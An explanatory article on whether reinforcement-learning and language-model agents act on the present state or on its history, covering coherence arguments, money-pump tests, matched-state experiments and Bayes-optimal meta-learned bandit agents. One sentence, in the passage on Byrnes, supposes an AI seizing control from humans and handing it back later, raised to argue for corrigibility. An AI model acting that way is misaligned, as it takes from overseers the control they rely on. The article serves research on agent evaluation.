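# Do trained AI agents act on the present state or on its history? The evidence from reinforcement-learning and language-model agents

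## What is the difference between caring about states and caring about histories?

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes, such as a chess program, a delivery robot or a person. An agent with state-based preferences cares only about the situation it is in or will reach, while an agent with history-dependent preferences also cares how that situation came about. For example, one shopper looking for a second-hand bicycle may care only about its condition and price. Another may turn down the same bicycle at the same price after learning that a thief once sold it, even if there is no chance that the owner will claim it and the theft changes nothing about what the shopper would get.

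Researchers now look for such preferences in two kinds of trained system. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A language model learns to continue text, and its developers then train it to follow instructions and, increasingly, to carry out long tasks with software tools. The past can affect the choices of both, but it is hard to say why. An agent with no preference about the past may still use it as evidence about the present, lose track of the present state, or react to how someone worded the options.

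### States, histories and policies

A state describes the situation at one moment, at the level of detail the tester has fixed. A history is the sequence of states, actions and observations up to now, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from beginning to end. A policy is the rule an agent follows to pick its action. It is Markov if it uses only the present state.

Most of reinforcement learning starts from a model known as the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent sees the state and picks an action. It then receives a reward, which is just a number, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. In a world like that, memory buys nothing. As long as the reward also depends only on the present state and action, some Markov policy does as well as the best policy with a memory. (If there is a deadline,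 the time left has to count as part of the state.)

How to define the state is a choice, and it affects whether an agent also needs the history. In chess, a player may castle only if the king and the rook have not moved before, so two boards with the same pieces on the same squares can allow different moves. Chess programs therefore store castling rights as part of the position. The present state then includes the relevant fact about the past, so the program can check whether castling is allowed without a list of earlier moves.

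Often the agent cannot see the whole state. A poker player, for example, sees her own cards and the betting but has to guess the other cards. Researchers call this partial observability, and here memory does help, because earlier bets are evidence about the hidden cards. An ideal player could summarize that evidence in a belief state, which is the set of probabilities she assigns to the possible hidden states given what she has observed. If two different rounds of betting leave her with the same probabilities and the same chips, she has no reason to play differently afterward. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, describes the belief state as the classical example of a derived state that restores the Markov property.

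### Three grades of preference

Write a trajectory as τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T), where s stands for states and a for actions. The narrowest kind of preference puts a utility on the final state alone:

U(τ) = u(s_T)

A traveller who only wants to be at home at midnight is like this. A wider kind, and the usual one in reinforcement learning, adds up a reward for each state along the way:

U(τ) = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_T)

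Usually a discount factor shrinks the later rewards. A traveller who enjoys every minute by the sea will take the coastal train, so a preference of this kind does take the journey into account. But past rewards don't affect what to do next. At any moment the sum consists of reward already collected and reward to come. The part already collected is the same whichever option the traveller now picks, so it cancels out of every comparison. Two travellers with the same r, on the same platform with the same trains to choose from, will rank the trains alike whatever each of them did that morning.

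The broadest kind lets U be any function of the whole trajectory. For example, a traveller may want to go home by a different route from the one she came by. Her utility does not split into a past part and a future part, and two people on the same platform who share this wish may want different trains if they came by different routes.

Behaviour can contradict a preference over final states alone. *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024) considers a deterministic MDP in which only the final state has value and the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. A policy of always staying put is optimal from state A only if A is worth at least as much as B, and optimal from B only if B is worth at least as much as A. The same holds for every pair of states, so the policy is optimal only if the agent values all final states equally. This result no longer holds if rewards can be chosen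 freely at every step, because any policy is optimal when the agent is rewarded enough for each action the policy takes.

Summed rewards also have limits when the states are fixed. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) imagined an agent that walks forever in one direction along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has utility 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back. Pitis also assigned utilities to four other walks. The utilities do not look irrational, but no three-state MDP with a fixed discount factor can reproduce them all.

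If the reward depends only on the level and the discount factor is γ, the values of the three constant walks fix the reward per step at 100(1−γ) on the low path, 0 on the middle path and 50(1−γ) on the high path. These rewards then fix the value of every mixed walk. For example, a walk with one step on the high path, one on the middle path and the rest on the low path must be worth 50(1−γ) + 100γ². Representing an agent that values this walk differently requires a richer set of states or a utility over whole paths.

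### Ngo's two definitions of coherent behaviour

An agent's choices are coherent, roughly, if they all fit one ranking. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classical version of this idea in a theorem about preferences between lotteries, which are probability mixtures of outcomes. If an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), it chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

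Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, pointed out that the theorem covers hypothetical preferences at a single point in time, whereas researchers observe a real agent's behaviour over time. Applying the theorem to behaviour requires defining the outcomes, and Ngo offered two definitions.

If outcomes are defined as world-states, each outcome is a snapshot of the universe at one instant. Each state has a fixed value, and its utility is that value plus the expected value of the best course of action from there. A coherent agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, and past events matter only as information about present or future states. If outcomes are defined as world-trajectories, each outcome is the entire course of the universe from beginning to end. Only one outcome ever occurs, and a coherent agent's next choice may depend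 on the past in any way.

Ngo's example is an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. (The money stands in for anything the agent values.) Let v(F), v(J) and v(B) be the dollar value of being in each city, with everything that follows included, and suppose that the agent could always have stayed where it was. Its purchases then imply:

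v(J) ≥ v(F) + 50
v(B) ≥ v(J) + 50
v(F) ≥ v(B) + 50

Together, they require v(F) to be at least v(F) + 150, which is impossible. So the agent is incoherent if it cares about which city it is in, but not if it cares about trajectories, since it may simply like round trips. This defence works for any behaviour, because some utility function assigns its highest value to exactly the trajectories in which the agent behaves that way. If preferences over trajectories are allowed, no observed behaviour can count as incoherent.

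Ngo also argued that sensible preferences can be about histories. An author might want to write a book that at least one person will read in every year of the next thousand. The state of the world at any single moment isn't enough to determine whether the author has succeeded, because records of earlier readers may have been lost or forged. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave a similar example of a musician who wants to play the whole of a great song and would not be content to play the last note while falsely believing that the rest came before it. Designers of reinforcement-learning systems can build staged goals like this with a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks which stage of a task the agent has reached. Ngo added that people who judge acts by duty or character care about histories, and that almost everybody judges acts this way some of the time.

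Another problem with world-states directly affects experiments. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is never in exactly the same state as before, because she is older and remembers the trip. Read strictly, then, we cannot use the world-state definition to show that anyone is incoherent either. In ordinary life people ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we say she changed her mind, though strictly the later offer leads to a state that includes a memory of refusing. No theorem rules out an agent that cares a great deal about that memory, and sometimes a memory ought to make a difference, as when a detour has taught the agent something useful.

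Ngo later added a note to the top of the essay saying he was no longer confident that the two definitions were useful, though he stood by its general argument. His doubt is fair if the aim is to predict what some future machine will do in the world at large, where nobody has defined the set of states. It matters less in a laboratory, where an experimenter has defined the states and it makes sense to ask whether an agent's choices depend on anything else.

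### What hangs on it for capable AI

The definitions grew out of an argument about advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, held that an agent with inconsistent choices will throw away things it values, as the traveller throws away $150. Strong optimisation should remove such waste, so highly optimised agents should look to us like maximisers of expected utility. Many people think a powerful maximiser with slightly wrong goals would be dangerous.

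Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, replied that the conclusion is true but puts almost no constraint on behaviour. For any policy, define U(h, a) as 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy earns 1 at every step and any departure from it earns less, so the policy maximises U. By this construction, a robot that only twitches is an expected-utility maximiser, and so is an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A". The theorem constrains behaviour more when outcomes are world states, but Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would be defined over world states. He agreed that nobody would build the twitching robot, but said that this is an empirical fact about the people who build agents and does not follow from the mathematics.

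*Consequentialism & corrigibility* (Byrnes, 2021) illustrates the same ambiguity with an example from Yudkowsky. A restaurant customer keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, returning again and again to the one he started with. He is wasting money if he cares which pizza he ends up with, but not if he is paying for the fun of making the waiter run to the kitchen. Byrnes wanted AI systems to care that humans remain in control. A ranking of distant future states cannot express that preference, because a system could seize control now, hand it back much later and still reach a state in which humans are in charge. He thinks an agent can have preferences about future states and other kinds of preferences at once, as people do.

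Another objection is to completeness, the axiom that an agent must either prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Plenty of people have no preference between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo, and would still have none if the Lisbon employer added a hundred euros a year. They are not exactly indifferent, since the extra money would then make them choose Lisbon, so their preferences have a gap. An agent with such a gap could trade the better Lisbon offer for Oslo, then trade Oslo for the original Lisbon offer, and end up with less than it started with. It can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule does not maximise expected utility, since its preferences are incomplete, but nobody can exploit it through such trades. The rule requires memory, because the agent's choice between Oslo and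 the poorer Lisbon offer now depends on what it gave up earlier, even though its ranking of the jobs has not changed.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replied to Shah that an agent with conflicting motives really does waste resources, even if an observer may be able to rationalise its actions. In her example, an assistant program agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than the $5 membership included. Some utility function ranks that exact sequence highest. But if the program's actual goals are a good membership and money in hand, it has a reason to change, its makers have a reason to change it, and a rival program without the fault will do better.

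Grace compared the situation to two parked cars. A couple in one are chatting happily, while a couple in the other cannot agree on where to drive. The cars look alike for now, but we should expect different things of them later.

She acknowledged that nobody knows how strong this pressure is, that hundreds of thousands of years of it have not made humans coherent, and that something without anything like preferences might not be subject to it at all. I think her reply succeeds against Shah if he is read as saying that coherence has no bearing on what capable systems will do, but it does not refute his narrower claim that intelligence alone does not determine what an agent's preferences are about.

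### Policy, belief and preference

An agent's policy, beliefs and preferences can each depend on the past. Suppose a cook is deciding whether to salt a soup. She remembers salting it ten minutes ago, so she leaves it alone; without that memory, she would add salt. Her policy depends on history, and so does her belief that the soup is salty enough, because the memory is her evidence for it. Her preference does not, since all she wants is a soup that tastes right. If she tasted the soup and found it flat, she would add salt regardless of what she remembered.

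Another cook has tasted the soup and agrees that it is flat, but still refuses to add salt because she believes a good cook salts a soup only once. Her preference is history-dependent. Until someone tastes the soup, the two cooks behave identically. A cook who has lost count of the pinches may oversalt the soup, but she is mistaken about the state of the soup, and we can't infer her preferences from that mistake.

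Haskell's paper gives the formal version. Let h be a history that ends in the present state, and let f and g be plans for everything from now on. Haskell begins with a single ranking of pairs, each made up of a history and a plan, which makes it possible to compare the same plan after a traumatic history and after an elating one. The preference conditional on h then follows directly:

f ≽ₕ g if and only if (h, f) ≽ (h, g)

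Here ≽ means "is at least as good as". We can isolate a preference about the past by comparing two histories that end in the same state and carry the same information about what will happen next. If the agent prefers f to g after one history and g to f after the other, its preference depends on history.

Whether a preference counts as being about states or histories depends on what the state includes, as with castling. Haskell shows how to group histories that end in the same physical state and that the agent treats alike, under every plan it might follow and after every further step. If the state also records which group the history belongs to, the preference depends only on this enlarged state. For a smoker, the strength of today's craving might capture everything that matters about years of cigarettes. Under extra conditions, Haskell can split the remembered part into a belief coordinate,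 which covers prediction and attitudes to risk, and a taste coordinate, which covers present enjoyment and patience. Without those conditions, the two may not be separable.

Asking whether a language model acts on the present state or on its history only makes sense once someone has chosen what counts as a state. A language model produces each word from its context, the text available to it, which includes instructions, the user's messages, its own earlier replies and the results of any tools it has used. In the middle of a long task, the context is a record of what has happened so far. Anything the model looks up is added to that record, and unless someone writes in a summary, the model has to work out the present situation from it.

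The experimenter has to stipulate what counts as the state. If it includes the whole context, every language model is trivially Markov, and two different pasts can never lead to the same state. If it includes too little, a difference in the past may carry useful information that the experimenter has overlooked. For a model that is booking a trip, the state might consist of the traveller's location, the money left, the bookings that still stand and the offers now open. Tests for history-dependent preferences begin by holding all of that fixed and varying what came before. But if one version of the log shows that a hotel has cancelled on the traveller twice, the hotel's reliability belongs in the state as well. A model that avoids the hotel may be avoiding it only to make sure the traveller has a room, and not because of any preference about the past.

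## What behaviour could tell the two kinds of agent apart?

Suppose an agent lives in a world with two places, A and B, and carries some coins. The experimenter defines the state as the pair (place, coins), so an agent at A with 10 coins is in state (A, 10). The agent likes having more coins, can turn down any offer and knows in advance which offers are coming.

No ranking of final states can produce path reversals, double refusals or costly cycles in this world. But these patterns of choice alone don't show that the agent cares about the past, which only the matched-state test varies directly.

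### Paying to leave and paying to return

In a path-reversal test, an agent at A with 10 coins pays 1 coin to go to B. The experimenter then offers to let it return to A for another coin, and the agent pays again. It is now at A with 8 coins.

Let u(place, coins) be any utility function that rises with coins. The places need not have a fixed price, so B may be worth more to a rich agent than to a poor one. If each purchase reflects u, then:

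u(B, 9) ≥ u(A, 10)
u(A, 8) ≥ u(B, 9)

Therefore u(A, 8) ≥ u(A, 10), which is impossible because u rises with coins. A plan can't explain the return trip either, because the agent had information about both offers and could have stayed at A with all 10 coins.

The derivation works only because the coins are part of the state. As *a confusion about preference orderings* points out, if "A" describes everything the agent cares about, an agent that goes from A to B and back has lost nothing. The loss comes from a fact about the world: nobody can get from (A, 8) to (A, 10) for free.

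The date may belong in the state too. In the discussion of that essay, a commenter imagined someone who likes green shirts at weekends and red shirts on weekdays, and who pays $1 to change every Saturday and every Monday. There is nothing wrong with these preferences. An experimenter can rule out such cases by having people trade tickets for the shirt they will wear on a fixed date, such as next Monday. If someone pays to swap a red ticket for a green one and then pays to swap back, the day of the week can't explain the reversal.

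A more serious problem is that the agent may enjoy the trip. A jogger who returns home tired, with less of the morning left, has made no mistake. If each move gives our agent enjoyment worth 3 coins, the round trip costs 2 coins and gives enjoyment worth 6, so the agent should keep going. This reward depends only on the present state and action. One reply in *money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* is that someone who likes going in circles has a preference about the dynamics, not the state. The experimenter can check for this by selling a circular tour that starts and ends at A, which an agent will buy if it wants the trip itself but not if it wants to be at B.

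An agent can pay for a round trip without using any memory of its past. For example, the rule "at A, pay to go to B; at B, pay to go to A" is a Markov policy, and an agent that follows it will keep paying until its coins run out. To test whether the past matters, the experimenter has to start a second agent at B with 9 coins and see whether it pays to move to A as readily as the agent that has just come from there.

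### Refusing to swap in either direction

Some agents keep whatever they already have. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described one in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that won't trade pepperoni pizza for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. An agent that was indifferent between the two would be willing to switch back and forth as long as switching was free.

In practice, switching usually takes some effort. Suppose A and B are now two objects, each worth 5 coins to an agent with entirely state-based preferences, and a trade takes effort worth 0.2 coins. The agent will still refuse to trade A for B, since it would end up with a value of 4.8 coins instead of 5, and it will refuse to trade B for A for the same reason.

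The experimenter therefore adds a bonus to each offer. Let v(A) and v(B) be the values of the two objects in coins, b the bonus and c the cost of trading. If the agent refuses B plus the bonus while holding A, and A plus the bonus while holding B, then:

v(A) ≥ v(B) + b − c
v(B) ≥ v(A) + b − c

Adding the two lines gives 0 ≥ 2(b − c), so the bonus cannot exceed the cost of trading. With a bonus of 1 coin and a cost of 0.2, each object would have to be worth at least 0.8 coins more than the other, which is impossible for any fixed pair of values.

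The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), uses the same device to distinguish indifference from a gap in someone's preferences, like the job-seeker's gap between Lisbon and Oslo. Wentworth compares an agent with such a gap to a committee in which one member wants pepperoni, another wants mushrooms, and each has a veto. The committee has no hidden favourite, and nobody can drain its money by offering it trades.

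But a double refusal has other possible causes. The agent may take the bonus as a sign that something is wrong with the new object, or it may turn down offers out of habit. Offering it an identical copy of A plus a bonus while it holds A would test for habit. Even without these complications, the agent may be acting only on the present state. What it holds is part of that state, so "keep what you have" is a Markov policy. This test doesn't show whether the agent's choice also depends on how it came to hold the object.

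### Loops of three or more

An agent can pass every two-way test and still lose money on a longer loop. In Gustafsson's example, a university offers a candidate one of three contracts: full professor at $5,000 (A), associate professor at $5,500 (B) or assistant professor at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the better title costs only a little pay. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot of money. (It is 1955.) The dean gives her contract A, then takes $20 to exchange it for C, $20 to exchange C for B and $20 to exchange B for A. If she starts with m dollars, her choices imply:

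u(C, m − 20) ≥ u(A, m)
u(B, m − 40) ≥ u(C, m − 20)
u(A, m − 60) ≥ u(B, m − 40)

So having A with $60 less would have to be at least as good as having A. No two of her choices contradict each other, since she would never pay to go straight back from C to A. The argument works for a loop of any length, with one line for each step.

A candidate who knows which offers are coming can avoid the loop by reasoning backwards. She can see that she would accept the last exchange, so accepting the second offer would leave her with A and $60 less. She would rather have C, so she accepts the first offer and refuses the second. Her preferences are still cyclic, but an experimenter would not see her complete the loop.

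Gustafsson found an order of offers that gets her to pay anyway. The dean first asks for $20 to let her keep contract A and make no more offers. If she refuses, he will offer to exchange A for B at no charge, and if she refuses that, A for C. She knows that she would accept C at the end, so the middle offer is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between B and A with $20 less, and she slightly prefers A with $20 less. She pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

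This reasoning relies on a principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, which says that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that real agents have memories. The candidate could plan at the outset to refuse all three offers, and stick to the plan. The objection is slightly overstated, because an agent can remember everything and still choose without regard to the past. But it matters a great deal for experiments, because separability is close to the property we want to test. An agent with cyclic preferences may avoid costly loops because it tracks its history and refuses to complete them.

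An agent's preferences can also depend on its history without being cyclic. In Wentworth's example, a traveller prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, and Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. On either trip the traveller goes to one city and stays there, so watching for loops would not reveal this dependence.

Some loops occur by chance. An agent that flips a coin to choose within each of three pairs can produce eight patterns, two of which are cycles, so it will look cyclic a quarter of the time. If it flips a coin over whether to accept each paid offer, it completes a two-step loop 25% of the time and a three-step loop 12.5% of the time. For an agent that accepts 90% of all offers regardless of content, these figures rise to 81% and 73%. The baseline therefore needs to match the tested agent's overall acceptance rate.

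Coin flips may be a poor model of noise in language models. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models made ten consecutive choices between two actions with prescribed probabilities. When the probabilities were equal and the models could see their earlier choices, five models switched actions in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 sequences from one model, Gemma 4, contained exactly five of each action, compared with about 12 expected from a fair coin. A model with this habit could pay to go back and forth between A and B without preferring either. A better baseline would be the same model's choices in the same sequence of offers, with options that differ only in their labels.

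### What the toy coherence theorem proves

Money and trades are not essential to any of this. Wentworth and David Lorell dispense with both in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, whose simplest case is the agent that always stays put. Their agent moves through a deterministic world until a fixed final time T, and only the final state has value. The value of an earlier state is then the best final value the agent can still reach from it:

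V_t(s) = max V_{t+1}(s′), taken over all states s′ that can follow s

Suppose a delivery robot will finish in room X, Y or Z. It can enter X or Y from either the north or the south corridor, but it enters X from the north and Y from the south. The first choice is optimal only if X is worth at least as much as Y, and the second only if Y is worth at least as much as X, so for both to be optimal the rooms must have equal value. Wentworth and Lorell call such a pair of choices an inconsistent revealed preference. If the choices are between two intermediate states instead, those states must have equal values, and so must the final states the robot reaches from them.

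If the robot is also inconsistent between Y and Z, all three rooms must have the same value. The theorem generalises this. When inconsistencies link all the final states, directly or through a chain, the policy is optimal only for an agent that values them all equally, and any policy is optimal for such an agent. Conversely, if the links leave the final states in two or more separate groups, we can always assign the groups different values under which the policy is optimal.

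Wentworth and Lorell add that the agent need not be perfect. If its choices fall short of the best by at most some small amount ε, the values of two inconsistently ranked states can differ by at most about ε. An agent whose choices can fall half a coin short of the best may reverse itself whenever half a coin is at stake, so experiments need larger stakes.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state and has no memory outside it, that nothing happens by chance, and that no reward arrives before the end. Uncertainty about the present state breaks the proof, partly because an agent may then act just to store information for later. The robot's policy is also Markov, since it depends only on which corridor the robot is in. So the theorem, like the path-reversal test, can show that an agent isn't pursuing any particular final state, but it can't show that the agent cares about its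 past.

It also needs different routes to lead to the same state. If X reached from the north and X reached from the south count as different final states, the robot never faces the same choice twice, so its choices cannot be inconsistent.

### Can an agent be in the same state twice?

A sceptic will say that routes never really meet, because the agent remembers which one it took, as Ngo's traveller does.

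Gustafsson considers a version of this objection in which someone says they don't mind having A, but do mind having A when they could have kept A for free. Distinctions like this could excuse any behaviour, so he treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. He argues that rationality requires indifference in this case.

An experimenter can define the state as place and coins, so that a memory of the loop counts as part of the past, without settling what is rational. Splitting a state in two, as Wentworth does with "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia", keeps the dependence on the past and only moves it into the names of the states.

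States recur often enough if the description is coarse. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) presents a system that reduces customer-support conversations to a few facts, such as which checks the agent has made and whether picture messages work yet. However a customer says that they are abroad, the system keeps only that fact. Two conversations that share few words can therefore be in the same state. But the system's rules may discard something relevant, such as how close the customer is to hanging up.

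With a model, unlike with a person, a tester can also make copies, give each one a record of a different past, and know that the copies are otherwise identical.

### Keeping the present fixed and changing the past

The matched-state test compares agents that reached the same state by different routes. Suppose each agent in one group starts at A with 10 coins, while each agent in another group starts at B with 12 coins and pays 2 to move to A. All of them are now in state (A, 10), and all receive the same offer to move to B for 1 coin. If 70 out of 100 accept in the first group and 40 out of 100 in the second, the experimenter has to explain a gap of 30 percentage points. State-based agents with the same beliefs and no other differences should show no gap beyond chance.

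The economists Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) ran this kind of test on students in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, offering them a choice between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14. One group chose straight away. The others first had to get through a gamble with a one in four chance of success, and got nothing if they lost. Some of them picked one square out of eight, knowing that six were losing squares. Others picked six of the eight squares in turn, knowing that only one was a losing square, so those who got through had survived six risky picks instead of one.

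Some theories of risk imply that people will evaluate the whole gamble, including the part already behind them, and take more risks. Research on mood, by contrast, suggests that people who have just been lucky become more cautious. Of the students with no history, 27 of 48 (56%) took the risk, compared with 24 of 50 (48%) after one earlier risk and 24 of 46 (52%) after six. These differences were well within what chance would produce.

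A near-even split could also mean that everyone was choosing at random. To check, Cubitt and colleagues gave the students hypothetical choices afterwards. About 53% preferred an 80% chance of £12 to a certain £8, but 88% preferred a 4% chance of £12 to a 5% chance of £8. The students were clearly responding to the options. Only 4 of the 144 students who made the main choice mentioned the past when they explained it.

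This is decent evidence against a large effect, but the groups were small. The 8-point difference between no history and one earlier risk has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −11 to +28 points, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Tests on language models can use thousands of runs, which makes smaller effects easier to detect.

Matching the present state helps separate its effect from that of history. As Cubitt and colleagues note, an earlier study of the television show *Deal or No Deal* found that contestants' appetite for risk varied with their luck. But lucky and unlucky contestants had different prizes left to play for and received different offers, so their present situations differed as well as their past luck.

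Finding no gap can also mislead, because an agent that ignores the state altogether will choose the same way after different histories. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) found that some language models playing games such as Liar's Dice did not change their actions with the state at many decision points. Experimenters can check for this by varying something that should affect the choice, such as the price of the move to B. If agents accept just as often when the price rises from 1 coin to 5, their indifference to history is not evidence of a state-based preference.

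An agent might take the same next step after two different histories and act differently three steps later, so one matching choice does not show that the histories are equivalent for that agent. For example, a traveller who wants to take a new route home behaves like any other traveller until the road forks. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) defines two histories as equivalent for an agent only if it would act in the same way after both, whatever it went on to observe.

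### Four explanations of a gap

If an experimenter finds the 30-point gap, it could have several explanations. The agents that started at B may have learned that B is unpleasant and be using the past as information. They may have lost count of their coins after two transactions and be mistaken about the present state. Their record may be longer than the other group's, or mention B first, and the wording may sway them. Or they may mind going back to a place they paid to leave, which would be a preference about the past.

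To rule out the first explanation, the experimenter gives every agent the same facts about B and assigns their histories at random. If agents chose their own histories, those that left B would probably be the ones that dislike it. Telling agents that the assignment was random also stops them from inferring anything from the history they were given.

The snapshot control deals with mistakes about the state. The experimenter adds a plain statement to both records: "You are at A and have 10 coins". The records stay in place because deleting them would remove the effect of any preference about the past, as well as any confusion. Experimenters can also ask the agent factual questions. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) asked models for facts such as the agent's location and inventory, and for a decision, in identical states. It asked each question separately, without showing the other questions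 or their answers, so the factual questions could not prompt a better decision. Correct answers show that a model can work out the facts, but not that it uses them when it acts.

To control for presentation effects, the experimenter varies the order, labels and wording of the options and makes the two records equally long. The experimenter can also use a placebo history, in which the same events happen to another agent. If reading that another agent paid to leave B has the same effect, the effect does not depend on the history being the agent's own.

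Here is how the results might look as the experimenter adds one control after another. The figures are invented.

| Controls in place | Accept after starting at A | Accept after paying to leave B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| Same facts, past assigned by lot | 69% | 48% | 21 |
| The same, plus a snapshot | 67% | 57% | 10 |
| The same, plus balanced wording | 66% | 60% | 6 |

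If the last 6 points exceed the noise, they may reflect a preference, but they could also come from the agent failing to act on what it knows and wants. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) treats this failure as a source of bad choices separate from wrong beliefs and undesirable preferences. It measures beliefs and preferences separately in a simple grid world.

One way to check whether the original gap comes from a preference or a mistake is to ask the agent to act for a client who values being at B 3 coins more than being at A and doesn't care how anyone got there. Paying 1 coin to move to B is then the right choice whichever history the agent has. If the agents that paid to leave B still refuse more often, they are making a mistake on the client's behalf, and the same mistake may explain the original gap. If they don't, a preference becomes a more plausible explanation.

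A preference should also be measurable in coins. If the agents that paid to leave B accept as often as the others once the fare drops from 1 coin to half a coin, then avoiding a return is worth about half a coin to them. Getting a similar figure with new wording and new places would be much stronger evidence of a preference than a difference in acceptance rates alone.

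## Does a reinforcement-learning agent's memory do more than track beliefs?

Small games of chance are well suited to matched-state tests because a researcher can calculate exactly what an agent's past reveals about the present.

Many of these experiments use bandit problems, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. The agent gets a limited number of pulls on two or more machines, called arms, which pay out with unknown probabilities. It has to try the arms to learn about them, but every pull on a bad arm is a missed chance to pull a good one.

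### How a network learns with fixed weights

A recurrent neural network has a memory, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. (The usual name is "hidden state", but this is part of the agent and not of the world.) Let x_t be the newest input, such as the last pull and its payoff, and m_t the memory. At each step the network computes an output y_t and a new memory:

y_t = f_w(x_t, m_{t−1})
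m_t = g_w(x_t, m_{t−1})

Here w stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In a bandit, the output gives the probability of pulling each arm. Earlier steps can affect that output only through the memory.

Meta-reinforcement learning trains such a network on a family of tasks. Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, describe the training as two loops. In the inner loop, the network plays one bandit from start to finish. The outer loop adjusts the weights to raise the payoff and draws a new bandit from the same family. Since the best arm differs from game to game, the network can do well only by trying the arms and remembering the results. After training, researchers freeze the weights, and the network learns which arm is better in each new game using only its memory.

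In theory, this training leads to a Bayes-optimal policy. Such a policy starts with the true odds of meeting each kind of task, updates them correctly as evidence arrives, and chooses the actions that maximise the expected payoff. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), a trained network approximates this policy if it is expressive enough and training finds the best possible weights. In practice, either condition may fail.

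### Why a belief state is enough

Let b(s) be the probability that the agent's belief state gives to hidden state s. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, give the standard update after an action a and an observation o:

b′(s′) = η · O(o | s′, a) · Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

T is the probability that the world moves from s to s′, O is the probability of the observation, and η makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The earlier history affects the new belief state only through b, so two histories with the same belief state will still have the same belief state after the next step if the action and observation are the same.

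Now work backwards from the end of the task. With one action left, the value of action a is its expected reward, Σ_s b(s) R(s, a), which depends on the history only through b. Suppose that the same is true of the best achievable value with k − 1 actions left. With k actions left, the best value is then:

V_k(b) = max_a [ Σ_s b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ_o P(o | b, a) V_{k−1}(b′) ]

Every term on the right depends only on b, so the best action does too. An optimal agent therefore needs nothing from its past except the belief state and the number of steps left. The argument fails if the reward depends on the past.

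*Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) notes that many tasks do not require the full belief state. For example, a doctor who would give the same treatment for any of three viruses does not need to know how likely each one is.

### Win then loss, loss then win

If each arm of a two-armed bandit is equally likely to have any chance of paying out from 0 to 1, statisticians write the initial belief about each arm as Beta(1,1). Each win on an arm adds 1 to its first number, and each loss adds 1 to its second. The arm's expected chance of winning is the first number divided by the sum of both.

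An agent pulls the left arm twice. If it wins and then loses, its belief about that arm goes from Beta(1,1) to Beta(2,1) to Beta(2,2). If it loses first, the belief passes through Beta(1,2) instead, but still ends at Beta(2,2). Either way, the next pull has an even chance of winning.

Suppose two pulls remain. The right arm, still untried, also has an even chance of winning, but the agent knows less about it and has more to learn. If the agent tries it and wins, the chance of winning there again rises to 2/3. If it loses, the agent can return to the left arm. Starting with the right arm is therefore worth:

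1/2 + (1/2)(2/3) + (1/2)(1/2) ≈ 1.08 wins

If the agent instead pulls the left arm and wins, the chance of winning there again rises only to 3/5, so starting with the left arm is worth:

1/2 + (1/2)(3/5) + (1/2)(1/2) = 1.05 wins

A Bayes-optimal agent pulls the right arm after either history. With only one pull left, though, the arms have the same expected reward, so an optimal agent may choose either. It could even base the choice on the order of its earlier results and still be optimal.

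A researcher can turn this into a matched-state test by giving copies of a trained agent the same results in different orders, with the same number of pulls left, and comparing the copies' action probabilities.

The test works only if the order of the results is uninformative. Suppose the arm's payout probability has a one in five chance of changing to a new random value before each new pull. The latest result is then better evidence about the next pull than the one before it. After a win and then a loss, the next pull has a 46% chance of winning, but after a loss and then a win it has a 54% chance. An agent that gives recent results more weight is then tracking its beliefs correctly.

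### Comparing a network with an ideal player

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared trained networks with ideal agents whose beliefs could all be computed. They used ten prediction tasks, such as forecasting the next flip of a biased coin, and four two-armed bandits, each lasting 20 steps. For each task they trained ten recurrent networks and tested them on 500 episodes.

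In the prediction tasks, the networks' forecasts were virtually indistinguishable from the ideal ones. In the bandit tasks, the networks earned almost exactly as much as the ideal player. Mikulik and colleagues compared earnings in the bandit tasks because a bandit can have several optimal policies. But this comparison cannot detect a network that uses its history to choose between equally good actions, and it will hardly register a mistake that reduces earnings by 0.03 of a win, as in the example above.

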